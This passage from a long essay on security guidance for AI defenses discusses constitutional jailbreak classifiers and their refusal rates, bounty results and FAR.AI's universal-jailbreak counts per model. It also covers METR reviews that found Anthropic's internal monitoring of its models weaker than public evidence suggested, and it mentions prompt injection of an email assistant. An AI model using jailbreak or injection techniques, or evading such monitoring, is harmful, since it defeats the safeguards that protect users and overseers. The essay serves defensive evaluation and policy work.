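This took more computation, so the researchers added a lightweight first check called a linear probe. Instead of running a second model, a probe does a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing. For one open model, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier that uses more computation, and the system combines the two scores.

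| System | Computing cost, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. The final system would increase compute by less than 1 percent if the older classifiers increased it by about 24 percent, as in the 2025 paper.

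The lower computing cost is the most convincing improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts working outside the bounty program put in substantial effort and found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row.

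### What a deployment record can show outsiders

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05 percent refusal rate by running the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is much better evidence about false positives than any benchmark, and only a company with many users can produce it. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system would interrupt one legitimate request in 2,000. Some users will be refused more often than average, since the 2025 paper found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

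The refusal rate doesn't measure the attacks that got through. An AI company can look for those by searching old conversations and watching forums where people share jailbreaks, but outsiders learn what it finds only if the company tells them.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much that can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page document, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In one section, Anthropic argues that its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against its wishes. The argument rests partly on how the company monitors the models when its own staff use them.

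METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), saw an internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

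This monitoring is separate from the jailbreak classifiers, so the review is not evidence that they are weak. But it does show that relying on a developer's public account can make someone too optimistic, even when the account is long and includes embarrassing material. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the developer's disclosures, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

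Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the report Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had better terms for a second review in November, on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

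Similar terms would work for a safeguard's deployment record. A reviewer could examine missed attacks and mistaken refusals, and the company could remove details that would help an attacker. Readers would at least know whether the removed parts mattered.

### Rules that name a standard

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety and security chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice.

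The chapter requires safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. It lists input and output filtering as one of several examples, so a company could meet the requirement with something like constitutional classifiers or another method that works as well. It does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack.

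European standards and industry documents also leave much of this open. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI that mostly cover processes, such as assessing threats, testing before release and monitoring afterward. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes types of safeguard, such as training models to refuse, detecting misuse and restricting access. A company can use all of these types and still implement each one poorly.

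Requiring the "state of the art" has an advantage over requiring a named technique, because the phrase's meaning changes as defenses improve. If the EU had required the classifiers of early 2025, it would now be requiring a system that costs far more to run than its replacement. But a company can't comply with a state-of-the-art rule, and a regulator can't enforce it, without knowing what the best developers do and how well it works. Those developers hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep some of it private. Sharma and colleagues, for example, left out some details of their method to protect the system.

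Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument about the danger of losing control of AI: "We can’t develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment". She says there are no settled methods for measuring that danger and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders could check. Jailbreak resistance is easier to measure, so a standard for it should be possible sooner.

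### A standard that lists attacks

FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI safeguards, has proposed a "Minimal Standard" that specifies which attacks a model should resist and leaves the choice of defense to the developer (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The standard is built from 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources. Attackers can combine these in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They tried each combination on a few harmful requests, then tested those that passed on more requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one subject area.

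| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These differences are too large to be explained by the details of the test. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The automatic graders missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked, so the true counts could be higher. The results also provide some outside support for Anthropic's account of its safeguards, although FAR.AI had previously tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

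A newer model is not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in any of the other four areas. The results for Google are for an older model than Gemini 4 Argon, which Kurakin and colleagues tested against prompt injection.

Even if a model scores zero on 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent, which would mean around 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations. The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, because running them against every model would have cost too much. Like OWASP's much smaller test, it includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass.

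Timm and colleagues acknowledge that passing the standard does not make a model secure. They say failing it proves that the model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, because other companies already resist the same attacks with publicly described methods. The standard is therefore useful for ruling models out, but a buyer who wanted to approve one would still need an adaptive test and a measure of false positives.

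They also keep their advice on defenses separate from the standard. The advice includes monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs, and testing combinations of attacks. If one of these techniques fails, they can change the advice without changing what a model has to resist. They plan to revise the list of attacks too, and readers will be able to tell from the version number which list a model passed.

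### Techniques are easier to follow and outcomes last longer

Developers can follow an instruction to install a particular filter, and an auditor can check that they did. But the instruction stays in place when the technique stops working, as happened with RC4.

A rule that requires an outcome, such as "no readily available attack should reliably succeed", doesn't go out of date in the same way, but somebody has to test whether the outcome is met, and the reviews of defenses for image classifiers showed that such testing is hard. A company that tests its own product has less reason to try hard to break it, and a small company may not know how.

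Guidance that states an outcome works well when capable attackers have a reason to test whether it has been met, as rival teams did in NIST's post-quantum contest. NIST's 2004 limit on the chance of guessing a password was also an outcome, but hardly anyone could measure it, so organizations copied the rules in the examples. If regulators ask for state-of-the-art safeguards without providing a test, companies will probably copy whatever examples they find in the code of practice.

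FAR.AI's standard reduces the problem by having one specialist group run the test and publish the results for everyone. Its weakness is that the results depend on that group's skill, funding and choice of attacks. It also covers only a few flagship models, so a developer can use it to choose a model but not to determine whether the finished application is safe.

### What a small developer can copy

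A small company can copy Anthropic's basic method by writing down what its assistant should and should not discuss, generating examples of both, and training a small classifier on them. Its filter would probably be weaker than Anthropic's, because Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both improved robustness.

Another developer can't easily copy Anthropic's testing. Anthropic paid out about $150,000 in its first bounty program and the public challenge, not counting staff time, and it had real traffic to measure refusals on. Many developers also can't use the probe, the part of the newer system that uses the least compute. It requires access to the main model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have. A company using an open model could train a probe, but it would still need training examples and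 people to attack the system.

Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of a simpler approach, asking a general-purpose model with no special training to judge each message. All three refused more legitimate requests and cost more to run than the trained classifiers. Timm and colleagues report that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

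To prevent misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, most small developers would do better to rent a model that already has strong safeguards. A cheat sheet could tell them to look for recent tests by outsiders and to check again when they change models, since a cheaper model may have much weaker protection.

Product developers would still have to deal with risks specific to their own products. Anthropic built its classifiers to recognize requests for help with weapons, so they would not stop a tutoring app from writing a pupil's essay or an email assistant from following a hidden instruction to forward an invoice. For the tutoring app, a small filter tested on a few hundred real conversations may be enough, because a mistake there does far less damage than helping someone build a weapon.

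## Weighing an early recommendation against a late one

Someone writing a cheat sheet usually can't pay people to spend thousands of hours attacking a new defense, as Anthropic could for its classifiers, and may wait years for someone else to test it properly. Until then, the writer can recommend the defense and risk being wrong, or leave it out and risk depriving readers of something that works. A short calculation gives the chance of failure at which these two risks balance.

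### The break-even point

Suppose a decisive test of the defense is *w* years away, and the defense will fail it with probability *p*. The other quantities are costs and benefits in a common unit, such as thousands of dollars per company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Yearly benefit of a defense that works, minus what it costs to run | 10 |
| *w* | Years until the test | 2 |
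| *c* | Wasted cost of adopting a defense that fails | 5 |
| *d* | Harm from false confidence, such as attacks that succeed because developers built nothing else | 30 |
| *r* | Cost of withdrawing the advice and removing the defense | 5 |

Waiting is a mistake only if the defense works, in which case readers lose *bw*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore (1 − *p*)*bw*. Recommending the defense now is a mistake only if it fails, so the expected cost is *p*(*c* + *d* + *r*). The two are equal when *p* is

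*p*\* = *bw* / (*bw* + *c* + *d* + *r*)

In the example, *p*\* is 20/60, or one in three, so the author should recommend the defense now if its chance of failing is lower than that, and otherwise wait.

If the author instead lists the defense as an extra layer, readers who heed the label keep their other protections, and a failure does much less harm. Lowering *d* from 30 to 3 raises the break-even point to 20/33, or 0.61. A defense with an even chance of failing would be worth listing as an extra layer but not as a primary defense. The label might discourage some readers from using the defense at all. If that cut *b* from 10 to 6, the break-even point would drop to 0.48.

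These numbers are invented. An author will rarely have good estimates of all five, but even rough ones can improve an argument. For example, OWASP's contributors might have made more progress on Fetch Metadata by asking how long a useful test would take and how much a failure would harm a site.

### When the test is slow or unreliable

The formula gives a loss in two years the same weight as an equal loss today. Discounting at 5 percent a year would reduce the later loss by about 9 percent, so leaving it out matters little unless the wait is long.

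Treating *d* as fixed matters more, because false confidence does more harm the longer a failure goes unexposed. With *d* fixed, moving the test from two years away to eight raises the break-even point to 80/120, or 0.67. But if false confidence does 15 units of harm a year, *d* is 30 after two years and 120 after eight, and the eight-year break-even point is only 0.38. A distant test is therefore a weak reason to recommend a defense sooner. Scheduled password changes went 25 years without a test and burdened users throughout.

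The test may also be wrong. Suppose it passes a share *m* of the defenses that should fail. Waiting then avoids only part of the loss, and the break-even point becomes

*p*\* = *bw* / (*bw* + (1 − *m*)(*c* + *d* + *r*))

If the test misses half of the bad defenses, *p*\* rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If it misses 90 percent, as a static test might, *p*\* rises to 0.83. *p*\* rises because waiting for such a poor test gains the author very little, not because the defense is any better.

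With a test that poor, the author should also consider leaving the defense out permanently. If a working defense would be useful for ten years, the loss from leaving it out is 100(1 − *p*), compared with 40*p* from recommending it now. Leaving it out is better once *p* exceeds 0.71.

Waiting can also prevent the test from happening, because some problems, like those with Content Security Policy, show up only after many sites have adopted a defense. A small trial with volunteers partly solves this.

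### Estimating the chance of failure

Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the defenses they tested, but that alone does not justify setting *p* close to 1, because they did not draw the twelve at random. If they had, the result would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 78 percent of such defenses fail. They chose well-known recent defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, and they wanted to show that the usual evaluations were misleading, so they had little reason to pick a defense they expected to survive.

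The bias could also go the other way, because well-known defenses may be better than average. If attackers seldom publish their failures, the defenses that survive will be missing from the literature. So twelve out of twelve doesn't give a value for *p*.

Athalye and colleagues came closer to a base rate for image classifiers, because they took their nine defenses from a single conference. They defeated or weakened seven, but with so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 97 percent.

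To get a better figure, researchers would have to fix the list of defenses before attacking any of them. They could take every prompt injection defense with public code from four named conferences in one year and draw 30 at random. They would decide in advance what counts as failure, give each defense the same attack budget, and publish all 30 results.

Another way is to count how many old recommendations last. Mark Neuman and colleagues did this for cardiology in a study described by Internal Medicine World Report. They checked whether 619 recommendations of the strongest class, from 11 US heart guidelines, appeared in the next edition. The guideline writers had kept 495, downgraded or reversed 57, and omitted 67. Recommendations that rested on several randomized trials lasted best.

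Someone could do the same for OWASP's cheat sheets, since GitHub keeps every version. They would need to define failure carefully, because authors also drop advice for being obsolete or obvious. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counts a reversal only if the same body later recommends against a practice without recommending a replacement. The second condition would exclude many failures in security, where authors who withdraw a broken algorithm normally name a replacement.

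An author who has a base rate can adjust it for the tests a particular defense has survived. Suppose 80 percent of new defenses fail. If 95 percent of the bad defenses and 99 percent of the good ones pass a static test, passing it lowers *p* only from 80 to 79 percent. Suppose an outside team then attacks the defense adaptively, and 20 percent of bad defenses and 95 percent of good ones would survive such an attack. Surviving it lowers *p* from 80 to 46 percent, and surviving a second, independent team lowers it to 15 percent. With the break-even points of 0.33 and 0.61, the author would wait after the static test, list the defense as an extra layer after the first outside attack, and call it primary after the second. Two teams that run the same attack tool would not count as independent.

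The label also affects what counts as a failure. A mail filter that stops 90 percent of copied attacks but few persistent ones has failed as a primary defense, though it may be adequate as an extra layer. The author therefore needs to decide how much protection to claim for the technique before estimating *p*.

### What advice costs the people who follow it

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, estimated the value of the time users spend following security advice, which security authors tend to ignore. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. Averaged over all users, that is about one second per person per day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow each day uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

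Valuing people's time at twice the minimum wage, Herley estimated that security advice taking each of 180 million US internet users one hour a year would have to prevent $2.6 billion in losses to be worthwhile. He concluded that people who ignore most security advice are behaving rationally. His comparison works better for losses that people can measure in hours or dollars than for something like leaked medical records, which nobody can make private again.

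Developers are in a different position, because one person's work can protect many others. Ten hours spent securing an application with 10,000 users comes to less than four seconds per user, and the developer may need to do it only once. But some defenses also take users' time every day. An assistant that asks for approval 40 times a day, at three seconds each, takes two minutes of a user's day, about 120 times the limit in Herley's example. If a defense like this has a negative *b*, which is possible even if it withstands every attack, nobody should recommend it, however small *p* is.

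Recommendations also compete for people's limited time. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 374 recommendations to ordinary users and had 41 security professionals rate them. The professionals considered 89 percent of them effective and put 118 among the top five things a user should do. Each professional saw only about 38 items on average and rated them in the abstract, which probably explains part of these results. Even so, the ratings would do little to help someone who has time for only five.

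Some of the professionals were also out of date. The study included the advice not to change passwords unless someone has compromised them, which NIST had adopted two years earlier. Every expert who rated this advice called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a user's risk by 30 percent.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that security advice piles up because new attacks keep adding defenses to the list and nothing removes them. A single successful attack can show that a defense is insufficient, but no observation can show that a defense is unnecessary, because the attack it guards against may still come. For example, Herley had used a six-character password at a large online store for 15 years without trouble, but this didn't prove that a longer one was pointless.

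A hidden drawback of labeling a defense an extra layer is that it can stay in guidance indefinitely even if it is useless. An attacker can refute the claim that a defense is sufficient, but the claim that it helps a little is very hard to refute. People do sometimes remove such defenses without proof that they are useless. Google dropped its XSS filter after finding no evidence of benefit and plenty of evidence of harm. But Google ran the browser and could see what the filter broke, while a cheat sheet author may never hear from readers whose sites a recommendation slowed down.

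### Whether readers notice the label

The higher break-even point for extra layers depends on readers treating them as extra. If half the readers ignore the label and rely on the defense alone, the average *d* rises from 3 to 16.5, and the break-even point falls from 0.61 to 0.43.

The evidence on how well readers pick up priorities is indirect and not very encouraging. Redmiles and colleagues also asked 1,586 members of the public about the 374 recommendations, and the public's priorities had little or no correlation with the experts'. But these people rated separate items, and none saw a page that sorted its advice into primary and additional defenses. Developers may do better, though one of OWASP's own reviewers took "primary" to suggest defense in depth.

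Many developers may look for code and never read the heading above it. *Make Them Change it Every Week!* (2023), a study of online advice about authentication, notes earlier findings that developers use online resources to make security decisions as they write code. *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Acar and colleagues found insecure practices in popular resources. A developer who copies OWASP's sample injection filter gets the filter without the warning about persistent attackers, unless the warning is in a comment inside the code.

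OWASP could test its labels fairly cheaply by giving 60 developers the same small application to secure, showing half of them a page with the labels and the other half the same page without them. If both groups stopped after installing the first defense, authors should assume readers will treat any listed defense as sufficient.

### Rating the evidence separately from the advice

Medicine has a more developed way to show how much evidence supports a recommendation. Many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest*, which covers patients whose hearts stop around the time of surgery, is a typical example. Its panel rated the evidence with GRADE and the strength of each treatment recommendation on a separate scale.

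GRADE has five headings for judging evidence, and they suit tests of security defenses surprisingly well.

| GRADE heading | What to ask about a defense |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the inventors run the test themselves? |
| Inconsistency | Do different attackers get very different results? |
| Indirectness | Did the testers use another model, task or kind of attacker than the reader faces? |
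| Imprecision | Did they make too few attempts to measure a rate? |
| Other, including publication bias | Would anyone have published an unfavorable result? |

Rating the evidence and the recommendation separately lets an author recommend something strongly on modest evidence and say so. This is sometimes right, such as when a precaution takes almost no effort. A recommendation can also be weak despite strong evidence, as with input filters.

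Grading evidence doesn't stop panels from making strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examined 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. The panels gave 5,338 recommendations their strongest class, but only 1,535 recommendations of any class had the best level of evidence, so at least 71 percent of the strongest recommendations rested on weaker evidence. Almost half of all the recommendations had the lowest level, which includes expert opinion. Grading does let outsiders count such recommendations, which for OWASP's cheat sheets would require tracing each reference by hand.

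### Why readiness levels fit defenses poorly

Engineers often rate new technology on the Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-level scale developed at NASA. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) adapts this scale to the prompts that companies write for language models. A prompt starts at level 1 with a description of the task and reaches level 9 when it runs at full scale with continuous monitoring. To be rated at any level, it must meet the requirements of every level below.

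Each prompt also gets scores in five areas, such as reliability, cost and resistance to attack, and every level sets a minimum for each area. In Guinard's example, level 4 requires at least 60 out of 100 for compliance and safety, so a prompt that scored 55 there could not reach level 4, however cheap it was to run. A guidance author could borrow this rule to exclude defenses that are easy to install but have never faced an adaptive attack. OWASP's rules currently allow such defenses.

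The order of the levels is less suitable. Testing against prompt injection comes at level 7, after the company has tuned the prompt for accuracy and consistency, so a prompt can reach level 6, "systemic robustness", without being tested against an attack. Guinard proposes the scale but reports no trial of it, so it is unknown whether two assessors would give the same prompt the same level.

Any scale of this kind is also a problem for defenses, because attackers adapt to them, whereas the heat, cold and radiation that a part must withstand in space don't adapt to the part. A scale based on deployment would have put RC4 at the top just before researchers broke it. An author who uses levels should allow a defense to drop several at once.

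### Review dates and withdrawal triggers

The break-even formula assumes that guidance changes on the day a defense fails its test. If an author reviews the page every four years, a failed defense will stay on it for two years on average. At 15 per year of delay, this raises *d* from 30 to 60 and lowers the break-even point from 0.33 to 0.22. With yearly reviews, the average delay is six months and the break-even point is 0.30. An author who commits to frequent reviews can therefore justify recommending a defense somewhat earlier.

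Few authors seem to work this way. Neil and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write security advice for the public, and 16 said they updated it after a new incident or trend. Only four mentioned removing or deprioritizing advice about obsolete technology. One university employee said someone should check that old pages were still relevant, "and I think that's an area that we're not really that good at". The interviewers recommend scheduling reviews in advance. More than half of the 21 were freelancers, who may have no say over a page once the client has it, so teams that maintain guidance for developers may do better.

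Studies of medical guidelines have supported reviewing them every three to five years, according to 2 Minute Medicine. That would be too slow for AI defenses, since defensive distillation lasted only eight months. It seems reasonable to review guidance on a new AI defense every six months, and guidance on something as settled as password hashing every several years.

A withdrawal trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that makes the author reconsider the recommendation at once. For a prompt injection filter, it could be "an outside team gets past this filter in more than half of its test cases, using a published method". For an extra layer that nobody can prove useless, the trigger could be failure to reach a minimum benefit, such as "in three months of logs from volunteer sites, the filter stopped fewer than ten real attacks". This addresses part of the problem Herley described, because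 the author has decided beforehand what would count against the defense.

Triggers can also prompt stronger advice, as Safari's support for Fetch Metadata could have done. But somebody has to watch for the event, and the volunteer responsible may have moved on. A date works better when nobody is watching, because readers can see that a page has passed it.

Neither method corrects the copies of a rule in other documents. Of the 21 writers, 20 drew on outside sources, nine of them on NIST and eight on PCI DSS, the card industry's standard. When a rule is withdrawn from one of these sources, the writers who repeated it have to notice and edit their own pages. The withdrawal cost *r* is therefore higher for a widely copied document, so there is more reason to wait before adding a recommendation to it.

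### When developers want one answer

Developers often want a single answer, which is why OWASP tells its authors to be opinionated. *Cryptographic Right Answers* (2024), a respected guide from the security consultancy Latacora, follows the same principle, as its title suggests. A developer who has an afternoon to secure an email assistant may close a page full of grades, dates and conditions and install the first filter they find in a search. Redmiles and colleagues partly support this view, since they urge experts to reduce their advice to the smallest set of practical measures with the most effect.

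The objection is a good reason to keep the page short, but the author can do the weighing without passing it on to the reader. Before writing an entry, the author estimates *p*, compares it with the break-even point and chooses a trigger. Most techniques will then not appear on the page, so the reader has fewer choices than before. The evidence rating and the reasons can go behind a link, where OWASP already puts academic discussion, for auditors and whoever reviews the page next.

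The main text needs only the instruction, its limit and a review date. The three-sentence entry on filters suggested earlier already has the first two, so it would need only "Review by June 2027" at the end. It gives the limit as an action, withholding risky permissions, because a developer who reads "evidence: moderate" still doesn't know whether to build anything else.
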